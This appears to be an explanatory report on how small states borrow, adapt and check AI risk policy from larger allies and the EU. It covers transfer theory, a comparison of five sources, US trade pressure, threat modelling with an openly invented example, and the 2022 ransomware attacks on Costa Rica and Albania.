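# How small states borrow and adapt AI risk policy from larger allies

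## Small states, larger allies and how policy crosses borders

On 4 June 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), which advises government bodies on preparing for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. It ends with thanks to Australia's Department of Home Affairs and signals intelligence agency for an advisory that the centre had "adopted for the New Zealand context". The Australian original, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *PSPF Policy Advisory 001-2026* (2026), has almost the same title and is also written for officials responsible for their government's own systems.

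AI risk policy is what a government does to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence, such as attacks on computer networks, unfair automated decisions and deepfakes (faked images or voices of real people). Small states seldom write it from scratch. They sign joint guidance with larger partners, adopt or imitate European Union law, and build national strategies from models published elsewhere. The source is the government or body whose policy others borrow, and the borrower is the government that adopts it. A template is a text that others reuse as a starting point.

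### What counts as small

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a small state. Here it means a country or self-governing territory of roughly ten million people or fewer, a threshold borrowed from diplomacy. In 1992 Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that now has 108 members, according to *Small States* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Shanmugam (2012), then Singapore's foreign minister, said in *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* that countries must have ten million people or fewer to join, and that the Forum never asks a member that outgrows the limit to leave.

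Academic studies use other population limits for small states. Thorhallsson (2018) reports in *Studying small states* that most studies in political science and economics set the limit at 10 or 15 million people, while others go as low as one or one and a half million. Randma-Liiv (2002) uses two million in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, a study of how civil services work. These differences matter because a finding about Malta or Iceland may hold only weakly for New Zealand or Norway, which have more than five million people each. Some scholars instead define smallness as a relation between two countries. In Thorhallsson's example, Denmark is the weaker party beside Germany and the stronger one beside Iceland. By the same logic, a government can borrow policy in one relationship and supply it in another.

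### What size changes

A small state needs most of the specialists that a large one needs, only fewer of each, so its officials hold several jobs. Randma-Liiv, drawing on studies of small administrations around the world, notes that separate posts for planning, inspection and guidance are less common there. Usually someone still does this work alongside other duties, but tends to give priority to the work they know best. A whole unit can prosper or collapse when one person arrives or leaves. The official who handles AI in such a government may also handle data protection and telecoms, and may have no colleague able to check a technical judgement.

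Even a state well above Randma-Liiv's threshold of two million can seem understaffed. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in September 2026 that researchers in computing and law wanted a national AI office or institute to oversee AI at home and give the country a stronger voice abroad. Their call is evidence that outsiders see a gap, but it does not show how many officials already work on AI.

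Small states also have no frontier developer at home to inspect or license, because the companies that train the most capable models are American and Chinese. They learn what a new model can do from its developer, from an ally's testers, or by using the product. Outfox's *Five Eyes cyber agencies issue call to action for AI risk* (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the centre was accessing frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks. That access is useful, but it presumably lasts only as long as the providers are willing.

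Small states also depend on other countries in the rest of the economy, where departments, banks and hospitals buy models and cloud computing from abroad, and in security. Thorhallsson writes that small states typically meet threats such as cyber attacks by cooperating with others, sometimes under a protector state and often through an international organisation whose pooled resources and rules they can use. Smallness also has advantages. Thorhallsson cites research that attributes small states' prosperity to nimble responses to the world economy, and other work on how they gain influence by concentrating on a few core interests and keeping a reputation as honest brokers. A short chain of command can also make a borrowed text quicker to change, if officials have time to read it.

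### Three forms of policy

A *security advisory* is guidance from a government agency on a threat and how to reduce it. Most carry no penalty, but a government can make one binding on its own departments. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes the Australian advisory of 2026 as mandatory for government entities. Many advisories come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and one small state, New Zealand.

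The Five Eyes partners publish some guidance together. On 23 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint statement on frontier AI, NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). NCSC's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written by six agencies from the five countries, covers AI systems that act on a user's behalf. New Zealand co-wrote these texts, whereas its advice of 4 June adapted a document that Australia had written for Australians.

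*Binding law* creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The main template is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, whose use can seriously affect people's lives, as in hiring or credit scoring. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The Act applies directly in small EU members such as Estonia and Malta. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not EU members but belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that extends the EU's single market to them. In return they adopt much EU law without a vote in the institutions that make it. EU rules can also spread to other countries through the Brussels effect, when firms apply them worldwide or governments pass similar laws.

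A *national strategy* sets out what a government wants from AI, which risks worry it, how much it will spend and what each ministry will do. It rarely creates legal duties, so the government can freely combine approaches from different countries. A poor choice may go unnoticed for years because no company or court has a reason to challenge it.

### Transfer and diffusion

Policy transfer is the use, in one political system, of policies or institutions from another. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) includes ideas and administrative arrangements in its definition, as well as a government's borrowing from its own past. It also includes negative lessons, so under this definition a ministry that studies a foreign AI law and decides against it has engaged in transfer.

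Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy across many governments, where one adoption makes others more likely. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), introducing a set of papers on the spread of markets and democracy, say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices abroad systematically influence a government's decisions. Any study of diffusion has to rule out the possibility that governments facing the same problem reached the same answer independently. Cheap and powerful AI models reached every country at about the same time, so some resemblance between national policies would have appeared without any borrowing.

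Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, adds that diffusion is a process and convergence is one possible outcome. He also recalls the statistician Francis Galton's 1889 objection to a comparison of marriage customs among different peoples, which was that some of the customs might be copies of one original. The same objection applies to counting the countries that have adopted an AI policy as support for it. If ten governments have the same clause on high-risk systems, and nine copied it from the tenth, perhaps only one of them considered it carefully.

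Research on policy diffusion overlaps heavily with research on policy transfer. Marsh and Sharman (2009), in *Policy diffusion and policy transfer*, call the two complementary, and observe that diffusion research looks for patterns and stresses structure, while transfer research stresses the people who choose. An official deciding what to do with a foreign text will mostly need transfer research, but diffusion research helps explain why the text reached that official.

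### Why governments adopt each other's policies

Gilardi, like Simmons and colleagues, sorts the causes of diffusion into four mechanisms. In the table, the coercion example describes a real country and the other three are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | Why the government adopts | AI example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results abroad change its estimate of what the policy would do | A ministry requires firms to report AI incidents after a neighbour's reports exposed faults that its regulators had missed | The policy worked elsewhere before the borrower adopted it |
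| Competition | It wants to attract or keep investment and trade | A government loosens rules on training data because a rival for the same data centres has done so | Direct economic rivals moved first |
| Coercion | A stronger party changes the costs of refusing | Montenegro, a candidate for EU membership, has to take over EU law, the AI Act included, in order to join | The stronger party wanted the policy and had a channel for pressing it |
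| Emulation | Other governments regard the policy as the proper thing to have | A government publishes an AI strategy because its neighbours all have one | Adoption spreads whether or not the policy has produced results |

Learning, in its ideal form, is the most respectable of the four. Policymakers begin with a belief about what a policy would do, see what happened elsewhere, and revise the belief more if the new evidence is consistent and less if they were already sure. In practice, officials take shortcuts, giving a vivid case too much weight or treating one early success as a general rule. Gilardi's example is Chile's privatisation of pensions in 1981, which other Latin American governments admired for a jump in savings that later turned out to have mainly other causes. He also discusses a small borrower, Switzerland, which took encouragement for its smoking bans from Italy. The Italian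 ban had gone smoothly despite the country's reputation for lax enforcement, and a leading Swiss newspaper concluded that a ban should be easy in Switzerland. AI policy offers less to learn from, because most of the laws and strategies are only a few years old and few have a record of results. Officials who appear to be learning from another country's AI policy may often be relying on its text alone.

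Simmons and colleagues expect competition to spread a policy more readily between countries of similar economic weight than from strong countries to weak ones. A small state competing for data centres should therefore watch other small states more closely than it watches the United States. Market access is the exception, as in the "California effect" and its European version, the Brussels effect. Gilardi describes how carmakers had to meet California's strict emission standards to keep selling there. Firms that have already paid to meet a strict standard abroad then have a reason to want it at home too.

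Coercion ranges from threats and conditions on money to much softer forms. Simmons and colleagues include monopolising information or expertise, which matters for small states whose knowledge of frontier models comes largely from allies. They also mention evidence that governments sometimes want outsiders to impose conditions, so that a minister can blame Brussels or the International Monetary Fund for an unpopular reform. Gilardi doubts that coercion belongs under diffusion, since it runs from the top down, but he covers it because so many others do. Its effects can be large. He cites an estimate that the prospect of EU membership explained about 40 percent of the variation in regulatory quality among countries leaving communism.

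Through emulation, a policy can spread without outside pressure or evidence that it works, because having it has become a mark of competent government. National AI strategies are a likely example, since they are easy to publish and a government without one looks backward. The mechanisms can also operate together, and it is seldom clear from the finished text which of them mattered most.

### How much crosses, and how transfer fails

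Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer. The AI examples here are illustrations.

- *Copying* is direct and complete transfer, as when an agency reissues an ally's advisory with only the names changed.
- *Emulation* takes the ideas behind a policy and leaves the details. A law might sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and then set its own duties for each level.
- *Combination* mixes several policies, such as a strategy with one country's ethics principles and another's plan for training staff.
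- *Inspiration* means that a foreign policy prompts a change whose final form does not draw on the original.

"Emulation" has two meanings. In diffusion research it describes a motive, adopting a policy because others think it proper, while Dolowitz and Marsh use it to describe how much is borrowed, namely the ideas without the details. New Zealand's advice of June 2026 falls between copying and emulation in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, with the country's own security standards replacing Australia's.

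They also place transfers on a scale from lesson-drawing, where a government looks abroad freely, to direct imposition. Transfer under a treaty obligation falls between the two. The EEA belongs there because its members chose the agreement, which now brings them laws they did not individually choose.

Dolowitz and Marsh identify three likely causes of failure when a country borrows policy. In *uninformed transfer*, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works at its source. A government might set up an AI testing body on the British model without realising how far the British one relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *incomplete transfer*, the borrower omits something that made the original succeed, such as the regulators and technical standards without which duties for high-risk systems have no practical effect. In *inappropriate transfer*, the borrower pays too little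 attention to economic, social, political and ideological differences between the two countries. For example, rules written for frontier developers would have little effect in a country without any.

Small states are probably most exposed to the last of these. Randma-Liiv cites the argument that many of their administrative problems come directly from copying large countries' solutions uncritically, and calls it questionable to draw lessons from large countries. Her own evidence is about how civil services are organised, where differences of scale matter most. Advice to install security patches promptly should transfer better than a design for a regulator with 200 staff.

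*The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research* objects that Dolowitz and Marsh's three causes redescribe aspects of failure as different forms of transfer, without giving independent reasons for the outcome. The objection is fair, because almost any failed policy will look incomplete or inappropriate in hindsight, and a successful one may have been just as incomplete. The terms are more useful before adoption, when an official can still find out how the policy works at its source and what it depends on there.

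## Choosing whose policy to borrow

Before comparing foreign policies, an official has to decide whether the country needs to borrow one. A government can borrow a policy, wait to see how other countries' rules turn out, or rely on the law it already has, and it can choose differently for each problem. A ministry might reissue an ally's advice on securing networks this month, leave lending software to the bank regulator, and put off a general AI law for two years.

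### Borrowing, waiting and existing law

Borrowing mainly saves work. A foreign law often comes with definitions, exceptions and guidance that two or three officials could not produce in a year, and lawyers abroad may already have found some of its faults. Borrowing also gives officials in both countries shared terms and a reason to stay in touch, which matters to a state that learns about new threats mostly from its allies.

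Borrowing an ally's AI policy may also help trade. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, from the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE, found that binding AI-related commitments in trade agreements were associated with about 13 percent more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and non-binding commitments with about 12 percent more. These figures concern treaty clauses, not domestic AI laws, and countries that already trade heavily in software may be more likely to sign such clauses. If the link is causal, the small gap suggests that a government could get most of the trade benefit without copying a binding statute.

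A government that waits can avoid copying someone else's mistake. The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission then proposed a delay, which many observers saw as a first step towards dismantling the law, Swissinfo reported. The delay took effect in July 2026, and according to the National Law Review the duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. A small state that had copied the original dates would today be enforcing rules that the EU does not yet enforce. But waiting also leaves people without help in the meantime when faulty software refuses them a loan or a job. Waiting is easier to defend if the government names in advance the date or event that will reopen the question, such as the first enforcement decision abroad.

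Existing law is attractive because it needs no new regulator. Switzerland, with about nine million people, relies on it heavily. In *Between rock and hard place*, Switzerland Global Enterprise tells companies that data protection law, financial supervision and medical device rules already cover many uses of AI. It also warns exporters that they must meet the EU's obligations to sell there, and that complying with Swiss law does not automatically satisfy them. Exporters in a country without its own AI law therefore still have to follow EU rules, with less help from home in working them out. Existing law is also weakest where a harm falls between sectors, as deepfakes often do, or where the regulator cannot make a foreign supplier hand over documents.

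### Five sources compared

The five most obvious sources are the EU, the Five Eyes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore. The EU has its AI Act, and the Five Eyes publish security guidance. The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries, has agreed a set of AI principles. Organisations use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to find and reduce risks in the systems they build or buy. Singapore, itself a small state, publishes governance frameworks for companies and a testing framework called AI Verify.

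| Source | Who wrote it | Legal force | What it assumes the user already has | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments, from a Commission draft | Binding in the EU, including on foreign firms that sell there | Regulators with powers of inspection, bodies that can assess products, technical standards | Single-market access for EU and EEA members; for others, rules that exporters may already know |
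| Five Eyes guidance | The five countries' cyber security agencies | Advisory, unless a government makes it mandatory for its own departments | Security staff, a list of systems in use, authority to patch or disconnect them | Intelligence sharing among the five partners; for others, only the text |
| OECD AI principles | OECD member governments | Non-binding recommendation | A government able to turn broad principles into rules | A shared vocabulary and comparison with other adherents |
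| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US government agency, after public consultation | Voluntary | An organisation with staff to test systems and take responsibility for risks | Practical guidance and mappings to other frameworks |
| Singapore's frameworks | Government agencies and the AI Verify Foundation | Voluntary | Companies willing to document and test their own systems | Testing tools and mappings to other frameworks |

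Only members of a group get the most valuable benefits in the last column, and copying the group's text does not make a country a member. A country outside the EEA that enacts the AI Act word for word still isn't part of the single market, and one that republishes Five Eyes advice still doesn't receive the alliance's intelligence. By contrast, anyone can download and use NIST's and Singapore's tools.

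The sources also have different audiences. The AI Act sets out how a state should regulate companies, while NIST's framework sets out how an organisation can manage its own systems. A ministry can therefore adopt NIST's framework for its own purchases quickly, without a vote in parliament. The OECD principles are general enough to fit almost anywhere, and New Zealand uses them in its national AI strategy, but the borrower has to work out nearly all the details.

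For most small states, the staff a policy requires probably matters more than whether it is legally binding. A voluntary framework that needs a testing team can be harder to use than a law that needs one inspector.

### Who was absent

Few small states had much say in these texts. The United Nations' 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles. Seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none.

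The sample leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, in which far more countries took part. It also records membership rather than influence, and a small country can sign a declaration that larger ones have already drafted. It does not directly cover the other four sources in the table, whose authors came from still smaller groups. UN News (2025) was still citing the figure when the General Assembly met on AI governance in September 2025, but it is best read as describing 2024.

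*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a response to the draft report from Brookings, a Washington think tank, identified the seven countries as the members of the G7 and called their lead unsurprising because AI has advanced most there. That is a fair explanation of who wrote first, but borrowers face the separate difficulty that those countries wrote with their own institutions in mind. Khorana and Mahate found a similar pattern in the AI provisions of trade agreements, with a small group of "rule-makers" that have standard templates and a much larger group of "rule-takers".

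Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from the UN's Geneva summit for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. The think tank expects it to strengthen the collective position of countries outside the leading group, but not to counter the dominance of the United States and China. Officials choosing a template this year will still be limited to texts that other countries wrote.

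### Mixing sources

Singapore, with about six million people, borrows from several sources and exports the result. Its main tool is the crosswalk, a document that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes one that NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published together in October 2023. Companies can use the crosswalk to see how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other.

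In June 2024, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matched Singapore's tests to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. For example, it pairs the standard's controls on roles and responsibilities with Singapore's checks on accountability. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) did the same for NIST's guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* also lists a mapping to the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

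A crosswalk costs little and changes no law. A company that has completed Singapore's checks can see which parts of the American framework it has already covered and which remain, and another small state could accept suppliers' evidence under either framework. But a crosswalk does not provide legal recognition. The foundation says its framework is consistent with the EU's, but the four texts on its list of crosswalks do not include the AI Act. Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* include a comparison with the *proposed* AI Act from January 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the final version.

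Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a theory of why this works for Singapore. Because outsiders cannot see how advanced AI models reach their answers, they have to trust certificates, audits and disclosure rules. Governments with credible institutions to run these can therefore gain influence, even over rivals that do not trust each other. Tran calls countries in this position "technological swing states", meaning that they have technical and political capacity and ties to both the United States and China but cannot impose rules on others.

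South Korea, with more than 50 million people, is an example of what Tran calls delay and hedging. It put off an irreversible choice between the United States and China, and obtained temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China with US equipment. Singapore practises "selective alignment", cooperating with different partners on different tasks. India, the third case, reframes the debate, for instance by pressing for AI that serves development.

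The theory is useful to an official mostly because it shows what a small state would need to copy these strategies. South Korea could bargain for time because both powers want its memory chips. A country without such an asset can also delay, but nobody will offer it a waiver to end the delay. Singapore has submarine cables, large data centres and a long record in standards, and Tran thinks partnerships based on its strengths in software and rules are easier to reverse than investments in factories. Tran calls the three cases an initial exploration and does not claim to offer a full causal theory. Even so, a government with two AI officials can follow Singapore in choosing a partner for each task and avoiding commitments it cannot undo.

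Evidence from regional bodies also points towards mixing. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analysed 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked quotations and developed themes by hand. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes but pursued them differently. To counter biased algorithms, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new products, while the African Union emphasises datasets that represent African cultures.

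The researchers use "functional equivalence" to mean that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes. A small state should therefore copy what a rule does and use local institutions to do it. Their clearest example is ASEAN's 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for formal companies would miss. But the documents are largely declarations, strategies and guidelines. These can show that governments share aims, but they are weak evidence that the different methods work equally well. An official who replaces an EU audit with a voluntary standard should check whether anyone has measured the standard's effect.

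A state that cannot mix policies freely may still be able to bargain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses access to a superpower's AI systems rather than policy borrowing, but it warns that countries that align with a superpower may also have to accept its standards and regulations, even where these conflict with domestic preferences. It recommends "informed dependence", in which governments sign a bilateral agreement covering each side's obligations, guarantees of access, control over data and the conditions for suspension. It also advises them to keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems, and to use assets such as location or energy to bargain when they align, which is when they have most to offer.

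Chatham House recommends hedging, or using American, European and Chinese suppliers together, only for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which can manage the coordination. Hedging takes expertise and can arouse suspicion in all three places. Smaller administrations may find it more realistic to pool effort with similar countries. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for partnerships built on complementary strengths. The Cayman Islands, for example, has a network of small peers to draw on. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises against cutting valuable partnerships or seeking self-sufficiency.

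### American pressure over the choice of model

Since 2025, choosing an EU model has carried a trade risk. In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against the EU over its treatment of American service companies. According to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, the office warned that governments copying the EU's rules could expect the same treatment.

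Washington has also written its position into trade deals. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* counts at least eight countries whose agreements or draft frameworks restrict digital regulation. The broadest versions bar the partner from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, or other measures that discriminate against US digital services. El Salvador, with about six million people, signed its agreement on 29 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *El Salvador and United States adopted Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). None of the signed agreements had entered into force at the time of the CSIS analysis.

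The clauses do not name AI laws, and CSIS thinks they mainly target regulation modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. But the clauses do not define discrimination, and *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) notes that obligations triggered by a size threshold could count as discrimination. A borrowed rule that covers only the largest AI models would fall mostly on American firms, so it could also be called discriminatory.

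Giardini used a database of digital policy to compare the eight months before a US memorandum on foreign digital rules with the eight months after. New restrictions on data flows fell by roughly a quarter, and developments in direct taxation of digital business fell by more than half. He does not claim that American pressure caused these declines. On AI he found only a limited effect, mainly in agreements with Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom that promise "pro-innovation" policy. But Centre for European Reform (2025) listed a weaker AI Act among Washington's main demands.

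Governments have responded in different ways. In 2025 the European Commission said that changes to its two main platform laws "were not on the table", according to PYMNTS. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission was negotiating a dialogue with Washington on digital regulation while still calling its rules non-negotiable. Brazil, another large market, kept its digital competition bill despite an American trade investigation.

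Malaysia, which has more than 30 million people, took a less confrontational course. Its agreement includes a footnote preserving its right to regulate in the public interest. Its trade ministry then explained publicly that the country had agreed only to apply its digital tax without discrimination, not to abolish it. Giardini suggests that other governments could likewise sign and use the time to find creative ways to carry out the commitment. This looks risky for a small state, since Washington has kept pressing governments that already have deals. The UK had publicised its decision not to follow the EU on AI, yet the United States still paused its technology agreement with the UK in December 2025, citing trade barriers that included digital taxes.

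Switzerland and Liechtenstein conceded less in writing, stating only an intention to continue without digital services taxes and to facilitate trusted data flows. Even so, the Swiss government delayed its draft law on online platforms during the tariff talks because, in the words Giardini quotes, "more important things come first".

The dispute grew on 24 July 2026, when President Trump announced an investigation into the EU (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026) linked the investigation to a penalty under the Digital Markets Act. For a small state considering the AI Act, the danger so far is mostly indirect. Its AI law could be drawn into a tariff negotiation that the state has little power to refuse.

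### A sequence for deciding

Suppose a country of three million people, outside the EU and the EEA, receives complaints that banks are refusing loans based on imported scoring software. An official could work through the choice in this order.

1. Describe the harm in a sentence and look for an existing law that covers it. If the bank regulator can already inspect lending decisions and order corrections, it can issue guidance, and the search for a foreign model may end here.
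2. List the commitments that limit the choice. A candidate for EU membership will have to take over the AI Act anyway. In this case the trade ministry finds a draft agreement with Washington that forbids discrimination against US digital services, so a duty on every lender looks safer than a duty on foreign software suppliers.
3. Decide what can wait. People are losing loans now, which argues for acting, but the EU will not enforce its own duties on credit scoring before December 2027. The ministry can require banks to explain refusals this year and postpone any formal assessment of the software until it sees how the EU's version works.
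4. Pick the source that deals with the problem, even if another ally would be flattered by the choice. The AI Act has the closest legal language on credit scoring, and NIST's or Singapore's framework may give banks a better way to test their systems. Five Eyes guidance would be the place to start if the complaint were about a hacked bank.
5. Mark every passage that depends on an institution the country lacks. Where the EU text relies on outside bodies to assess products, find a local substitute or leave the duty out.
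6. Ask the source government for what the text does not supply, such as training, test results and notice of amendments, and get the answer in writing.
7. Choose the least binding form that would still stop the harm. Here that is probably an instruction from the bank regulator, with the source, its date and a review date recorded in it.

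## Checking that the policy addresses the country's own threats

A borrowed policy reflects what its original drafters thought endangered their own country. To check whether the same dangers apply at home, an official needs a threat model, which states what the government wants to protect, from whom or what, how harm could occur, and how bad it would be. Two or three pages are enough for a small state. Officials can draw much of the information from existing incident logs, police fraud reports and the staff who run the hospital's computers.

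### Writing the threat model

The check starts with a list of what the country needs to protect, with each entry specific enough to test a policy clause against. "Critical infrastructure" is too broad, but "the hospital booking system" or "the network that all ministries share" will work. Ten entries are probably enough, each with the name of the official responsible. Some should be things the public rarely thinks about, such as diplomatic files. *Risky Bulletin* reported in December that hackers had breached a system at New Zealand's foreign ministry (Cimpanu, 2026).

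The second step is to ask who or what might cause the harm. An ally's list of adversaries helps, but a national assessment such as NCSC NZ's *Cyber Threat Report 2026* (2026) is a better base where one exists. AsiaOne's *New Zealand says China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the same agency called China the country's most persistent and capable state-backed cyber threat. An ally's text would probably omit geographic reasons for a threat. Mitchell's *NZSIS warns security threats intensify across New Zealand* (2026) reports the security service's view that New Zealand attracts foreign states partly because of its position in the Pacific and its role as a gateway to Antarctica.

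Some harms have no attacker. *New Zealand's Cyber Security Strategy 2026–2030* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026) describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down supermarket checkouts and disrupted Christchurch Airport in July 2024. Medical AI trained on data from foreign patients, which has worried critics in New Zealand, could also cause harm without an attacker.

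The next thing to check is how attacks are carried out. DPMC traces many cybercrimes to badly protected login details, unpatched software and wrongly configured systems, which attackers can exploit without AI. But it also notes that AI produces more realistic phishing emails in several languages. This presumably matters most in countries with a little-spoken language, where foreign fraudsters' mistakes used to give them away.

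The last step is to estimate the consequence of each threat in days, people or money. When criminals attacked the Waikato health board in May 2021, its hospitals lost clinical data and phone lines and had to cancel or delay surgery. In December 2025 attackers stole the records of around 100,000 patients, about one New Zealander in fifty, from the health portal Manage My Health. When the threat is to secrets, the consequence depends on how long they need to stay secret. In *Hele Norge må bytte kryptering* (Johnsen 2026), the Norwegian cryptographer Håvard Raddum asks whether it would be all right for someone to read your email in five years. It would be for most email, but not for asylum files or the names of police informants, and a foreign intelligence service can record encrypted traffic today in the hope of reading it later.

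Each threat should then fit into one sentence with all four parts, such as "Criminals use a stolen password to enter the shared government network and encrypt the hospital's booking system, and surgery stops for two weeks."

### Setting each clause against it

For each imported clause, the official asks which of these threats it would interrupt, and at what point. The official could try this on the advice in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC NZ) published in April 2026. Requiring a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication) means a stolen password is not enough to get in. Dividing the network into segments could keep an intruder in one ministry from reaching the hospital. In a country whose ministries buy all their software, the advice to check in-house code with AI would interrupt none of the threats,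 but the centre's question about how to get assurance from outside suppliers becomes one of the most important on the list.

Clauses that match none of the country's own threats can be removed, or kept in an annex in case the threat appears. Checking each threat against the policy is at least as useful, because it shows which threats no clause covers. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet estimates that the country loses more than $1.6 billion a year to cybercrime, mainly through online fraud, so a borrowed policy about state hackers would do little for the victims.

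Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate. DPMC concedes that New Zealand's scattered reporting channels discourage people from reporting incidents and obscure the overall picture, and smaller administrations may well have less to go on. International counts help somewhat. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites one database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but treats such monitors only as a sign of a trend. In a country of half a million people, a police officer who remembers the last five fraud cases may be a better guide than these counts.

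### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The policy comes from a large ally with frontier AI companies, whose ministries already have good backups and secure logins. The borrower is an island state of 400,000 people with no AI developer, one network for all its ministries and one foreign cloud supplier. Officials in each country score the threat each control addresses from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence, taking existing protections into account. They multiply the two scores and rank the results.

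| Imported control | Source: likelihood × consequence | Source's rank | Borrower: likelihood × consequence | Borrower's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the files of frontier models from theft | 5 × 5 = 25 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 |
| Screen AI researchers for links to foreign spies | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 9 |
| Patch internet-facing systems within two days | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 |
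| Keep AI agents out of power-grid controls | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 |
| Label AI-generated election material | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 6 |
| Keep offline backups of government records | 2 × 5 = 10 | 6 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 1 |
| Require multi-factor login for remote access | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 |
| Test benefit-claim software for bias | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 |
| Call back before paying on a voice or video instruction | 3 × 2 = 6 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 |
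| Plan for losing a foreign AI or cloud supplier | 1 × 4 = 4 | 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 |

The source's first two controls drop to the bottom of the island's list because the island has no AI models to steal. Backups and secure logins move to the top because a single intrusion could stop every ministry at once. The plan for losing a supplier moves up six places, and patching stays third. An official who adopted the source's top five controls first would have delayed four of the island's top five.

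Multiplying the two scores is crude because it gives a frequent nuisance the same result as a rare disaster (5 × 1 and 1 × 5), and officials may reasonably want to move the disaster up. It also helps to change individual scores by a point to see which rankings hold. If the likelihood of losing the supplier were 2 instead of 3, that plan would fall from fourth place to joint fifth. Protecting frontier model files would stay in the bottom two even if both of its scores rose by a point. Only rankings that stable should settle an argument. The scores measure only the danger, so a control that works badly or costs too much can still rank high.

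### Three attacks in 2022

In April 2022, the Conti gang, Russian-speaking criminals who encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, attacked the finance ministry of Costa Rica, a country of about five million people. Tax and customs systems went down, and importers had to use paper. The gang demanded $10 million and later $20 million. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May, and at the end of that month another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals.

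The security firm AdvIntel traced Conti's entry to stolen credentials for the finance ministry's remote-access service. In September 2021, seven months before the attack, American agencies had published an advisory that listed stolen credentials among the gang's usual methods and recommended multi-factor authentication and divided networks. Allied guidance therefore covered both the attacker and the route, but Costa Rica lacked the protections.

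In July 2022, a cyberattack took down government websites and online services in Albania, a country of under three million people. The FBI and CISA, the US cyber security agency, attributed the attack to Iranian state hackers who called themselves HomeLand Justice. The hackers had entered about 14 months earlier through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and they finished by encrypting files and wiping disks. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2019, and in May 2020 the same two agencies had listed it among the ten most exploited flaws.

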